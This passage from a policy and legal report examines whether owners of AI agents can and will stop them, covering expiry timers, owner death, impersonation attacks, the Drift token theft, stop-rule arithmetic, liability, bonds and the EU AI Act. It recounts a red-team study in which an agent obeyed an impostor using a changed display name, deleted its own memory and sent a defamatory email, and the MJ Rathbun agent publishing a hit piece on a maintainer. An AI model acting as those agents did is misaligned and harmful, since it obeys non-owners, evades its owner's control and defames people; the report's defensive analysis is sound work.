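A timer that won't expire for hours doesn't protect against fast harm. The shopkeeper's agent can spend its whole budget in 20 minutes, while a timer renewed daily has an average of 12 hours left. The owner may also renew out of habit, so a renewal shows that she can respond but not that she has checked what the agent is doing.

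### When the owner dies or loses capacity

Without such a timer, an agent will usually keep running after its owner dies, because nothing in the software depends on her being alive. Her death has legal consequences, but they mostly depend on people who first have to find out about it.

Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal's death ends the agent's actual authority only once the agent has notice of it. Older American law ended the authority immediately, even if nobody knew. The newer rule protects a human agent who keeps buying in good faith for a client who has died. It fits software badly because a program won't learn of the death on its own, and until somebody informs the supplier or the sellers, the estate is the party that needs protection. If a court instead treated the program as the owner's tool, it would have to explain how the owner could make an offer after dying,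 and the law hasn't settled that question.

Incapacity is harder because it often has no clear date. Under the Restatement, a principal's loss of capacity ends the agent's authority once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal to lack capacity. An owner in a coma may recover, so her agent's authority may continue for months. An owner with advancing dementia might still renew the timer each morning with her thumbprint. A durable power of attorney can give a trusted person authority that survives the owner's incapacity, but the statutes on such powers assume that the agent is a person.

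Under German law, by contrast, an instruction to act for someone and the authority that depends on it survive that person's death or incapacity unless the parties intended otherwise. After a death, the heirs can revoke that authority.

If the shopkeeper dies at noon in the United States, the general rule is that her 40 open bids lapse at once, even though the sellers don't know. In Germany, a seller can normally still accept them. The marketplace's computer will probably award the auctions in either country, so an American executor would have to argue afterwards that there was no contract. Bids that won before noon bind the estate in both countries. If the shop is a company, her death doesn't affect the bids, because the company is the owner.

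An insolvent firm usually still owns its agents, but someone else makes its decisions. In Germany, powers of attorney over the firm's assets lapse when the proceedings open, and an administrator takes over. In an American liquidation, a trustee takes control and can often recover unauthorised payments made after the filing. Either official has the right to stop the firm's agents, but the employees who knew which agents existed and where they ran may have left weeks earlier.

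An executor faces the same difficulty. She has authority to halt the agent from the day a court appoints her, but she may not have the passwords or know that the agent exists. Most US states have a uniform law that lets executors request access to a dead person's online accounts or ask for the accounts to be closed. Companies have up to 60 days to comply after they receive the paperwork, and the shopkeeper's 30-day mandate would have expired by then. In Germany, the Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that heirs take over a dead user's contract with a social network, including access to the account. The same reasoning could plausibly cover a contract with an agent's supplier.

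Some online services have their own timers for absent users. Google lets people choose a period between 3 and 18 months, after which it treats the account as inactive and can notify a relative or delete the data. An agent that signs in to its owner's account every day could accidentally defeat this timer, because the account may never look inactive.

### Agents that nobody inherits

Agents rarely lack a legal owner. When someone dies without heirs, the estate generally passes to the state, and in the United Kingdom the property of a dissolved company passes to the Crown, which can refuse it. Someone therefore almost always has the right to stop an agent whose owner has died or dissolved, but an official who has never heard of the agent won't use that right.

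Living owners can also orphan an agent by forgetting it, much as Knight forgot its old function. An agent that checks suppliers' prices every night could keep running this way, and still have the shipping-service key that the shopkeeper gave it and never cancelled.

An orphaned agent probably keeps running until its mandate or token expires, the bank closes the account, the hosting company suspends the server for non-payment, or a relative unplugs the computer. This is another reason to prefer permissions with an end date, since expiry is one of the few things that would stop a forgotten agent.

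Money is a less reliable limit if the agent can earn some. Suppose an agent has 600 dollars in a cryptocurrency wallet and costs 50 dollars a month to run. With no income, it lasts a year. If it earns 30 dollars a month from small jobs, it lasts 30 months, and if it earns 50, it can pay its own costs indefinitely. If the agent holds the only key to the wallet, an heir who discovers the agent can't stop it by taking the money. She would have to persuade the hosting company to switch off the server.

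### How far to rely on the owner noticing

Owners seem likely to notice in time when the harm is slow, affects them and shows up somewhere they already look. Summer Yue noticed within minutes that OpenClaw was deleting her email, and the figures on Claude Code suggest that many people watch an agent that is working in front of them. The assumption that owners will notice in time is weak for an agent left to run for days, or one that can do most of its damage in a few minutes.

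The delays described above range from 45 minutes at Knight to about eight months for the January 2026 incident. We can't estimate a failure rate from them, because owners who catch a problem early rarely make the news and nobody can report a harm that no one noticed. Knight's case is still important. The owner was present, was losing a fortune and was able to stop the system, so it is hard to see why a less motivated owner with fewer staff would do better against an equally fast failure.

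The practical solution is to rely less on the owner noticing a problem. A spending limit that blocks orders automatically works while the owner is asleep, and a timer that she has to renew herself limits how long an agent can run after she is gone. Neither helps much when an agent stays within its limits, has an owner who renews on time, and harms people she never hears from. For example, no spending limit would have stopped the false murder tip, because it cost nothing.

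In such cases the first to notice may be the one harmed. Hugging Face noticed, and it could stop the agents because they were on its servers. It couldn't have asked their owner to stop them anywhere else, because it didn't know who the owner was.

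## When the owner is compromised or impersonated

Control depends on the true owner, and no impostor, being able to stop the agent. This can fail in three ways. In a lock-out, an intruder takes over the shopkeeper's agent and changes the passwords, so he can run it and she can't stop it. With stolen credentials, a thief copies the agent's keys and uses them from his own computer, so the harm continues even if she stops the agent. In a false stop, an impostor halts an agent that was doing useful work.

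### A changed display name

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers tried to break six agents running on OpenClaw. Each agent had its own virtual machine, where it could run any command, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. Each had an owner, but other people could write to it too.

The stranger in Perez's example, who stopped an agent by using its owner's name, was one of these researchers. He first asked an agent, Ash, for private information about other users. Ash refused and referred him to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed his display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again, because a Discord account keeps the same ID when its display name changes.

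The attack worked when the researcher opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name. Ash obeyed an order to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, changed its own name and adopted new instructions that gave the researcher administrative access.

This was both a false stop and a partial lock-out. The handover was probably less complete than it sounds, since the new administrator existed only in the agent's instructions, and Chris's control of the virtual machine didn't depend on those. An owner who could control the agent only by chatting with it would have been much worse off.

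Someone posing as the owner could use the same weakness to give the agent orders as well as stop it. Nine days later, another researcher posed as Chris in the same way and had Ash email an invented, defamatory warning to its whole mailing list.

Some people tried to stop an agent without posing as anyone else. After Ash published researchers' names without their consent, one researcher pressed it to make amends and then demanded that it leave the server. Ash agreed and announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, though it kept answering whenever someone new wrote to it. After more than an hour Chris, its owner, told it that it could stay, and it did. The owner's control worked here, although Ash had already agreed to leave at the demand of someone who wasn't its owner.

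### What the case studies can show

One success is enough to show that an impostor can stop an agent, and Shapira and colleagues set out to show only that such failures exist. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded, but the team didn't document every failed attempt, so we can't calculate a success rate or tell from the study how common these failures are.

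The conditions were also unusually favourable to an attacker. The testers were trying to cause trouble, and the set-up went against OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people write to an agent directly. Putting the owner's fixed Discord ID in the agent's standing instructions would have made this trick much harder. But that fix works only on Discord, so an agent that also takes orders by email would need a separate fix for email.

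Some broader evidence suggests that agents defer to false authority. In the larger tests of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), an automated attacker discovered without human guidance that it could succeed against several models by impersonating sources that agents tend to trust, such as compliance policies and internal memos. Those attacks imitated documents rather than owners, so they bear on the premise only indirectly.

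Perez treats agents that obey too readily as a near-term concern alongside agents that resist being stopped, and concludes that a stop has to rest on controls the agent can't alter. This seems right for impostors too. If ordinary code checks the sender's account before acting on a stop command, an impostor gains nothing by sounding convincing.

### An owner who can't prove who she is

Stricter checks can keep out the real owner. In another test, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, from a personal address. He claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents correctly refused to cooperate, since the story was false, but the same refusal would have kept Andy out if it had been true.

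They checked it poorly. They asked for confirmation on Discord, where Andy's account replied, "I am still me, your creator." Someone who had stolen the account would have written much the same thing. The researcher then offered a photograph and answers to personal questions, but Doug turned these down too, saying that accepting them would be "letting you define what counts as proof".

Doug's reasoning is hard to fault, but it would have shut out a genuine owner who had lost her accounts. An owner and the company that hosts her agent can avoid this by agreeing, before anything goes wrong, on how she will prove her identity. The shopkeeper could register a printed recovery code or a spare security key with the company and keep it in a drawer.

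She also doesn't have to persuade the agent. She can go to the hosting company, the bank or the marketplace, and ask them to cut it off. The trouble is that these companies often check a customer's identity by email. Suppose her agent can read her inbox, and an intruder has hijacked the agent:

1. The intruder asks the hosting company to reset her password.
2. The company emails a reset link to her address.
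3. The agent reads the email and passes the link to the intruder.
4. The intruder sets a new password, replaces her phone number and deletes the email.

The shopkeeper might not find out until she tries to log in. The usual advice is therefore to keep the stop control on a separate channel, with an email address, phone and security key that the agent can't use. This costs little and would have blocked the attack at step 3.

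### The theft of Drift's tokens

A separate channel doesn't help when the thief bypasses the agent. Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many had connected it to Salesforce, the service where they keep customer records, and Drift's maker, Salesloft, held the OAuth tokens for these connections. In August 2025 intruders used stolen tokens to copy the records. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* reports that they targeted more than 700 Drift customers.

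According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept its code, between March and June. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud servers and took the tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), investigators at Google and its security firm Mandiant, found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thefts from Salesforce began as early as August 8 and continued until at least August 18. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on August 20.

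The internet company Cloudflare was one of the victims. According to Cloudflare (2025), the intruder first logged in to the company's Salesforce records on the evening of August 12, then spent several days looking around and measuring how much there was to take. In the main theft, on August 17, the intruder took the text of customer support cases in just over three minutes. The revocation came three days later, on August 20, and Cloudflare heard on August 23 that it was affected.

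Who could have cut the intruders off sooner depended on the kind of credential.

| Credential | Who cancelled it | When | Time since first known misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens for Salesforce | Salesloft and Salesforce, for every customer | August 20 | 12 days |
| Tokens for Google email | Google | By August 28 | Up to 19 days |
| API keys that customers had set up themselves | Each customer, in each connected service | After a warning in late August | Varied |

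These are minimum figures for how long the credentials were at risk, because the companies haven't published the date the intruder took them.

Customers could also cancel their own Salesforce tokens, but at first they didn't know they needed to. Salesloft's first notice, on August 20, described "a security issue" and asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. It didn't say that anyone had stolen the tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). The business software company Workday disconnected Drift and invalidated its tokens after learning of the problem on August 23. Customers had lost control over who used their tokens without knowing it, partly because a thief with a valid token looks much like the software that normally uses it.

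The security company Zscaler provides the clearest evidence that stopping the agent isn't enough. It had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons but left the token active, planning to retire it by the end of August. The intruders used it in the meantime. Zscaler revoked the token as soon as Salesforce alerted it, "even though it didn't really matter by that point", its security chief told CyberScoop.

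The Drift case also counts against the idea that the owner alone should hold the stop. Salesloft and Salesforce cut off every customer's Salesforce token at once without waiting for the customers. If only Cloudflare could have revoked its token, the token would have worked for at least another three days. In this instance the intruder had already finished, so the central revocation probably saved Cloudflare little, but an intruder who was still copying records would have had three more days to do it. (The supplier that made this rescue possible was also the one that had lost the tokens.)

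Revoking Drift's tokens didn't cancel other credentials that the intruders found in the stolen records. Cloudflare searched its stolen support cases and found 104 of its API tokens, which customers had pasted in while asking for help. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

### Making a stolen token useless

One intended victim, the sign-in company Okta, avoided the intrusion without a stop of any kind. It had set Salesforce to accept requests only from approved internet addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that intruders tried a stolen Drift token from an unapproved address, and Salesforce refused it. Nobody at Okta knew about the theft at the time.

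Okta also recommends binding each token to the software that requested it, with a mechanism called DPoP. The software has to prove with every request that it holds a secret key, so a thief who has only the token can't use it. Okta sells products that support DPoP, but the reasoning is sound, and AP2 similarly ties a mandate to the agent's own key.

Neither measure gives complete protection. An intruder who got far enough into Drift's servers might have copied the secret keys as well, or sent the requests from Drift's own addresses. Address limits also take a lot of work to set up, and many services don't offer them, but they would have stopped this attack at Cloudflare and Zscaler, where revocation came too late. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* describes a similar attack, beginning in late October 2025, in which intruders replayed tokens stolen from another supplier, Gainsight.

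### Easy stops and guarded stops

Owners can protect themselves against being locked out by giving more than one person the power to stop the agent. But an attacker could impersonate any of these people, and a false stop can do damage. For example, a thief might halt an agent that monitors for fraud. Requiring several people to agree makes false stops harder, but it also makes it more likely that a needed stop won't happen.

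Suppose the shopkeeper, her husband and her bookkeeper can each stop the agent. Each is unreachable 10% of the time, and an attacker has a 2% chance per year of taking over each person's account and using it to stop the agent. Assume for now that these events are independent.

If any one of three people can stop the agent, a needed stop fails only when all three are unreachable. If each is unreachable 10% of the time, independently of the others, the probability of that is 0.1³, or 0.1%. An attacker needs only one of their accounts to cause a false stop. If each account has an independent 2% chance of being compromised in a year, the yearly risk of a false stop is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%.

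If two must agree, a needed stop fails when at least two are unreachable. The probability is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The same formula with 2% in place of 10% gives a false-stop risk of 0.12% a year. (This slightly overstates the risk, because it counts two accounts that an attacker takes over at different times in the same year.)

| Who can stop the agent | Needed stop missed | False stop in a year |
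|---|---|---|
| The shopkeeper alone | 10% | 2% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Any two of three together | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| All three together | 27% | 0.0008% |

The two columns aren't comparable, since one is a risk per emergency and the other a risk per year. To choose between the rules, the shopkeeper has to estimate how often emergencies happen and what each kind of failure costs. Suppose she expects an emergency every five years, a missed stop would cost her the whole 5,000 dollars, and a false stop would lose her an auction worth 200 dollars. The expected cost is then about 13 dollars a year if any one holder can stop the agent, 28 dollars if two must agree, and 104 dollars if the shopkeeper is the sole holder.

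The answer changes for an agent that reorders a clinic's medicines. If a false stop there also costs 5,000 dollars, letting any one person stop the agent costs about 295 dollars a year, compared with 34 if two people must agree. The right level of protection for a stop therefore depends on what the agent does, and a product that offers every owner the same level will suit some of them badly.

### Easy to stop, hard to restart

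A common arrangement is to let any one holder stop the agent but require two to restart it. An attacker who takes over one account could halt the shopkeeper's agent but couldn't restart it for his own purposes. The yearly risk of a false stop stays at 5.9%, while the risk of a hostile restart is 0.12%. But the holders would have to wait to restart the agent 2.8% of the time.

This makes sense when pausing the agent would do much less harm than leaving a hijacked one running, as with most shopping agents. It also requires that stopping the agent destroy nothing. The person impersonating Ash's owner had it delete its memory as well as shut down, and restarting an agent doesn't restore deleted files. A safer stop command would freeze the agent, keep its records and leave deletion to a separate command with stricter checks.

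The attacker could also stop the agent again each time the others restarted it. The other two holders therefore need the power to suspend the third's access, but an attacker with two accounts could use that power to shut out the real owner.

Restarting can be slow even without an attacker. Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5, 2025 to strengthen its security and brought it back on September 16, though it still had to restore many of Drift's connections to other services. Customers were without their chatbot for eleven days. That was reasonable after such a theft, but it would be a long outage for a false alarm.

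### When independence fails

The arithmetic depends heavily on the three holders failing independently, and in practice they often won't. The shopkeeper, her husband and her bookkeeper may use the same phone network, store their passwords with the same company, or be unreachable at the same time because they are all at a wedding.

Suppose each person is still unreachable 10% of the time, but 1% of the time a shared cause makes all three unreachable at once. Suppose also that half of each person's 2% risk of compromise comes from a single attack that would take over all three accounts.

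| Who can stop the agent | Needed stop missed | False stop in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 1.1% (was 0.1%) | 4.0% (was 5.9%) |
| Any two of three together | 3.3% (was 2.8%) | 1.0% (was 0.12%) |

Each rule loses most of its particular advantage. Letting any one person stop the agent was supposed to make missed stops very rare, but they become about eleven times as common. Requiring two to agree was supposed to prevent false stops, but they become almost nine times as likely. Adding a fourth or fifth holder would barely help, because the shared cause would affect them too.

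In November 2025, an outage took down a large part of Cloudflare's network and also locked customers out of the dashboard they use to control their Cloudflare services, when they were most likely to want it. The dashboard was mostly still working, but Cloudflare reported that most users couldn't log in. The login page relied on a Cloudflare tool for telling people from bots, and the outage had disabled that tool.

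Cloudflare then set out to revise its "break glass" procedures for emergency access and to remove circular dependencies so that it "and our customers, can act fast". In May 2026 it announced that it had finished. Cloudflare's business is keeping other people's websites running, and it still overlooked such a dependency, so a shopkeeper is unlikely to find all of hers just by thinking about them. She is more likely to find them by trying the stop with her usual phone switched off and her main email account logged out.

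Doug and Mira made a similar mistake on a smaller scale. Each took the other's agreement as confirmation that the emailed story was false, but both were relying on Andy's Discord account. Two holders provide little more protection than one if both would call the same number to check a request.

### How far owners control the stop

The premise of control can hold reasonably well against impostors. Ash accepted a false owner because a language model was judging who was speaking, and ordinary software has long had better ways to verify identity. If the stop control requires a security key and is on an account the agent can't reach, a stranger can't use it by changing a display name, and the owner can still use it after a stranger has misled the agent. It isn't clear how many owners have set up their stop control this way.

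The premise is much weaker for credentials that a supplier stores. Drift's customers had chosen the chatbot and given it access, but Salesloft stored the tokens, and the customers' own controls were of little use until someone told them about the theft. An owner in that position shares control with the supplier. Before connecting an agent to anything important, she should find out who else can cancel its access and how quickly they would tell her if they did.

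## When the harm falls on third parties

An owner may know what her agent is doing and be able to stop it, but still let it run because the harm falls on other people. The premise of will rules this out, but it can happen without bad intent if she compares only what the agent earns her with what it costs her.

### What the owner gains and what others lose

Suppose the shopkeeper's agent has started sending sellers far more questions than it needs to. It sends 600 an hour, and each takes about 50 cents' worth of a seller's time to answer. She didn't ask for this, but the answers help the agent find cheap stock. Whether she stops it depends on four quantities:

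- *g* is what an hour of running earns her, here 100 dollars.
- *c* is what that hour costs her, here 10 dollars in fees.
- *h* is what it costs other people, here 300 dollars.
- *s* is the share of *h* that she expects to pay, for instance in damages.

Everyone together is better off if the agent stops when

*c* + *h* > *g*.

An owner who considers only her own money stops it when

*c* + *s* × *h* > *g*.

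In the example, an hour of running costs 310 dollars in total and earns 100, so the agent should stop. But the shopkeeper stops it only if 10 + 300*s* is more than 100, which means *s* must be above 0.3. If she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the sellers will make her pay in full, her expected cost is 85 dollars an hour. She still expects to gain 15 dollars an hour, so she lets the agent run.

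Rearranging the second condition gives (*g* − *c*) / *h* as the share she has to expect to pay. This share shrinks as the harm grows, so even weak accountability can lead her to stop an agent that does enormous damage. With *g* and *c* as above, the figures are as follows.

| Share of the harm the owner expects to pay | She stops only if the hourly harm to others exceeds | Largest net loss to everyone per hour while she runs on |
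|---|---|---|
| All of it | $90 | $0 |
| Half | $180 | $90 |
| A quarter | $360 | $270 |
| 5% | $1,800 | $1,710 |
| Nothing | She never stops | No limit |

Harms just above 90 dollars an hour are the hardest to stop, because the owner will stop the agent only if they expect to pay for nearly all of the harm. Letting the agent keep running also matters least in these cases.

The model is too pessimistic about most people, who care at least a little about strangers. If the shopkeeper treats a dollar of somebody else's loss like 10 cents of her own, that adds to the 25 cents she already expects to pay per dollar of loss. The total of 35 cents is enough to make her stop the agent.

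But she can only respond to harm she knows about. If she believes the questions cost sellers 80 dollars an hour, she will let the agent run even if she cares about the sellers as much as herself, because 10 + 80 is less than 100. The sellers know the real cost, but they may have no way to tell her.

### When the owner can't pay

The share *s* also depends on the owner's wealth. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A person is judgment proof if she can't pay the damages a court orders. The threat of damages gives her a reason to be careful only up to the value of what she owns, because she can't lose more than that in a claim for money.

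Suppose a court could take at most 3,000 dollars from the shopkeeper, and she expects the sellers to claim all their losses. At 300 dollars an hour, their claims reach 3,000 dollars after ten hours. If she notices the problem after four hours, another hour would cost her 310 dollars in claims and fees and earn her 100, so she stops the agent. If she notices after twelve hours, the claims already total 3,600 dollars, so another hour would add nothing to what she pays the sellers. It would cost her only 10 dollars in fees and earn her 100, so she lets the agent run. An owner who notices late can therefore have less reason to stop the agent, as well as less harm left to prevent.

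This assumes she can spend or hide the hourly gain before the sellers collect. If they would take the gain too, she has no financial reason to keep the agent running, but hardly any reason to stop it either.

Rare disasters create the same problem before anything has gone wrong. Suppose an agent usually harms nobody but has a one-in-a-thousand chance each hour of wiping a supplier's records, which would cost the supplier 300,000 dollars. The expected harm is again 300 dollars an hour. An owner with 30,000 dollars can pay for only a tenth of the damage, so her expected cost is 30 dollars an hour even if a claim is certain to follow the loss. She would need to have more than 90,000 dollars of her own at risk for stopping to be worth it to her.

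Owners can also limit what they stand to lose. If the shop is a company, the supplier can normally claim only the company's assets, not the shopkeeper's house. Someone who runs several agents could put each one in a separate company that has almost no assets.

### The case of MJ Rathbun

An owner can know that an agent has harmed someone and still leave it running, as happened in February 2026 when an agent called MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of matplotlib. The project requires a human who understands the code to be involved in any new contribution. After Shambaugh rejected a change from the agent, it researched him online and published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom".

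Shambaugh had no way to reach the owner. In his first account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), he explains that no central company could shut the agent down because people run OpenClaw on their own computers. Moltbook, a social network for agents, required only an unverified X account. He could only publish an appeal to whoever had deployed the agent, offering them anonymity.

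The agent published an apology but went on submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh later analysed its public GitHub activity and published the results on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent had worked day and night for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into that stretch and kept working for the remaining 51.

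The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, and described the project as a "social experiment". The Shamblog quotes the statement at length. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, and gave it very little guidance after that. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me".

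In a statement, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. But the agent reported the angry reaction afterwards, and the operator replied, "you should act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator didn't explain why in the statement.

If the statement is true, the other three premises largely held, since the operator could have shut down the virtual machine, knew that something had gone wrong, and faced no impostor. But the operator lacked the will to stop the agent. Shambaugh guesses that the operator was "too interested in seeing their social experiment play out to pull the plug".

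Nobody has verified the statement, though, and the operator had a motive to play down any involvement. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human had only pretended to be an agent. The regular activity through the night supports the first explanation, but it doesn't rule out a short instruction from the operator during those 59 hours. If the operator ordered the attack, this is a case of complicity instead.

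Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The account became inactive soon afterwards. The operator may have stopped the agent because of Shambaugh's request, but may already have planned to do so, since a late post on the agent's blog was called "Before The Lights Go Out". The agent could also have kept running under another name.

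The model fits this case fairly well. The operator's gain was mostly satisfied curiosity. The agent ran on an isolated machine with its own accounts, so it could do little damage to the operator's data. Isolating an agent is sensible security advice, but here it protected only the operator. The agent also used models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did. Because the agent posed little risk to the operator, who had almost no chance of having to pay for harm to others, a purely selfish operator would have had no reason to stop it, however much it harmed Shambaugh.

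The model doesn't explain why the operator came forward even though staying silent would have been safer. Conscience, public pressure or a wish for attention may have played a part.

### Making the owner pay

If owners fail to stop their agents because they expect to pay too little for the harm, the law could make them pay more. That option is a good argument for leaving the power to stop an agent with its owner. An owner who had to pay for all the harm would stop the agent exactly when stopping was best for everyone, even if she were selfish. She would also keep it running when it did more good than harm, which an angry third party with a stop button might not. The law wouldn't need to decide in advance which agents are dangerous.

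For this to work, the person harmed has to find the owner and prove the harm, the owner has to have enough money, and money has to be an adequate measure of what was lost. Suppose each of these four conditions holds 70% of the time, independently of the others, and the owner pays nothing if any fails. She then pays 24% of the time (0.7⁴), which is below the 30% needed to stop the shopkeeper's agent. Each condition would have to hold about 74% of the time to reach that threshold. So the agent could keep running even under a legal system that does reasonably well at every step.

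Finding the owner is often the hardest part. daily.dev's *Online harassment is entering its AI era*, a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports experts' view that neither the technology nor the law provides a way to trace agents to their owners. Blycha and colleagues write that current protocols can show that an agent exists and that somebody authorised it technically, but not who is legally responsible for it. Hugging Face also had difficulty finding the owner when agents broke into its servers.

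Even a claimant who can name the owner may have to show that the owner was careless. Blycha and colleagues say it is an open question whether owners should face strict liability, which would make them pay without proof of carelessness. They argue that owners will find it increasingly hard to claim they couldn't have foreseen the harm. Courts generally ask whether a person could have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it happened, and many cases of agents exceeding their instructions are now public. The argument seems right for an owner who gives an agent broad access and then ignores it, but less clearly so for one who took ordinary precautions.

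Liability should work best against a large, easily identified company. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Whatever the outcome, a case like this gives every large developer a reason to stop its agents sooner, but it doesn't change the incentives of someone like MJ Rathbun's operator.

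Harm is hard to prove when each person loses very little. The sellers who answer the shopkeeper's agent together lose 300 dollars an hour, but none of them will sue over a question that took 50 cents' worth of time to answer. A joint claim would help if the sellers could find one another and a lawyer willing to take the case.

Fault can also be hard to establish when one person loses a lot. Shambaugh worried that an employer might one day ask a chatbot about him and receive the agent's version of events. If he lost a job because of it, he would probably never find out, let alone be able to prove it. In his second post, he estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then published an article that attributed invented quotations to him, apparently produced by another AI system,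 and later withdrew the article. A court would have to decide how much of this was the operator's fault.

Money can't restore a reputation or bring back someone who has died. A large enough payment can still deter the owner, because she responds to what she has to pay, whether or not it helps the victim. But the court has to value the loss in money, and if it sets the value too low, the owner will run the agent for too long.

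Courts could compensate for a low chance of catching the owner by raising the damages. If only one owner in four has to pay, charging that owner four times the harm makes the expected payment equal to the harm. This works only if owners have the money. In the example of the supplier's records, quadruple damages would be 1.2 million dollars, but an owner with only 30,000 dollars would be no more careful than before.

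### Insurance and bonds

Compulsory insurance solves part of this problem, as it does for cars, because the insurer can compensate victims when the owner can't. But it can also make the owner less willing to stop the agent. Once the shopkeeper has paid for a policy that covers everything, another hour of harm costs her nothing except perhaps a higher premium next year, which gives her only a weak reason to stop the agent today.

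Insurers can deal with this by leaving the owner to pay part of each claim. In the shopkeeper's case, her share would have to be more than 30% to work, even if the sellers were certain to claim. With a 40% share and a one-in-four chance of a claim, she would expect to pay only 10% of the harm. Insurers can also exclude harm that happens after the owner has received a complaint. She would then face the full cost of letting the agent run on, but compensation for people harmed after the complaint would again depend on what she owns.

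In later work, Shavell found that compulsory insurance makes people more careful if the insurer can observe how careful they are and set the premium accordingly. If it can't, the insurance may make them less careful than they would be without it. Insurers could observe the care of agents' owners quite well, because an agent's software can record when a complaint arrived and when the owner stopped the agent. Setting the premium is harder without a history of claims. *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, a Casualty Actuarial Society magazine article that discusses Shambaugh's case, refers to "uncharted waters for actuaries".

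With a bond, the owner deposits money before the agent starts and loses some or all of it if the agent does harm. A marketplace could require one from every agent that trades there. The money is available from the start, so nobody has to find out what the owner is worth. A bond can even work when nobody knows who the owner is, because the deposit belongs to the agent's account and an anonymous owner still wants it back. This makes a bond better suited than liability to a case like MJ Rathbun's.

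A reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested that open-source projects charge agents about 100 dollars in bitcoin to submit code. A refundable deposit would be fairer, since owners of useful agents would get their money back. If the shopkeeper had to deposit 3,000 dollars for 30 days and could otherwise have earned 5% a year on it, she would lose about 12 dollars in interest.

The bond has to shrink gradually to keep giving her a reason to stop. If she loses all 3,000 dollars at the first complaint, the bond no longer affects what she does next. Suppose instead the marketplace deducts 300 dollars for each hour the agent runs after a justified complaint. She then pays for the full harm and stops at once. A deduction of just over 90 dollars an hour would also make her stop, but the marketplace doesn't know what she earns, and charging for the actual harm lets agents keep running when their gains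 exceed it. At 300 dollars an hour, the deposit would run out after ten hours, leaving her in the same position as an owner with no assets.

Somebody still has to decide whether a complaint is justified. If the marketplace starts the deductions whenever anyone complains, a rival could stop the shopkeeper's agent with a false report. If it waits for a full investigation, the harm continues until the investigation ends. A bond also protects only people who deal with the agent somewhere that requires one. It would not have helped Shambaugh unless GitHub or the site that hosted the blog had required one.

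### A legal duty to stop

The law can also order owners to stop an agent instead of making it expensive to keep running. The EU's AI Act does this for some systems by placing one duty on the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, and another on the deployer, which uses the system and is usually what this report calls the owner.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply high-risk systems in such a way that the people overseeing them can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. This applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so the provider has some room to decide what kind of stop a system needs. The deployer must be given a means of stopping the system, but the duty doesn't oblige anybody to use it.

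The second duty, in paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 26*, does concern will. Deployers have to monitor a high-risk system. If they have reason to think that using it according to its instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they have to do two things:

1. inform the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay
2. suspend their use of the system.

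Perez objects that the Act doesn't specify who may order a stop. That is a fair criticism of Article 14, but Article 26 partly fills the gap. It requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and it specifies when the deployer should stop, guidance that Knight Capital's staff did not have.

The duty to suspend also avoids two of the problems with liability. A victim doesn't have to prove a financial loss, and the deployer has to act on a reasonable suspicion before any harm has happened. But the authority will often depend on the deployer to report the problem, and an owner who wants to keep the agent running may not want to report it. The wording of the duty also refers to risks that arise when the deployer follows the instructions, so it may not literally apply to an owner who ignores them, although she breaks a different rule in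 the same article.

In the model, a fine adds to the cost of letting the agent keep running. If the shopkeeper in the example expects to pay nothing to the people harmed, the expected fine has to exceed 90 dollars an hour to make stopping the better choice. The Act's maximum fine for a breach of a deployer's duties is far larger, at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with lower limits for small firms. So the fine is unlikely to be too small to deter a solvent company, and the chance that an authority finds out matters more.

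### Who has to stop, and from when

Both duties apply only to high-risk systems, so few of the agents described so far would fall under either. The law firm Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes the two main groups of high-risk systems. The first is safety components in products that need an outside safety assessment, such as lifts and toys. The second is systems used for listed purposes, such as employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing, unless they pose no significant risk.

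Neither duty applies yet. The original date for the listed purposes was August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it in July. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in producing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that were to carry out assessments. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the new dates.

| Agent | When the two duties apply |
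|---|---|
| Screens job applicants for an employer | Normally from December 2, 2027 |
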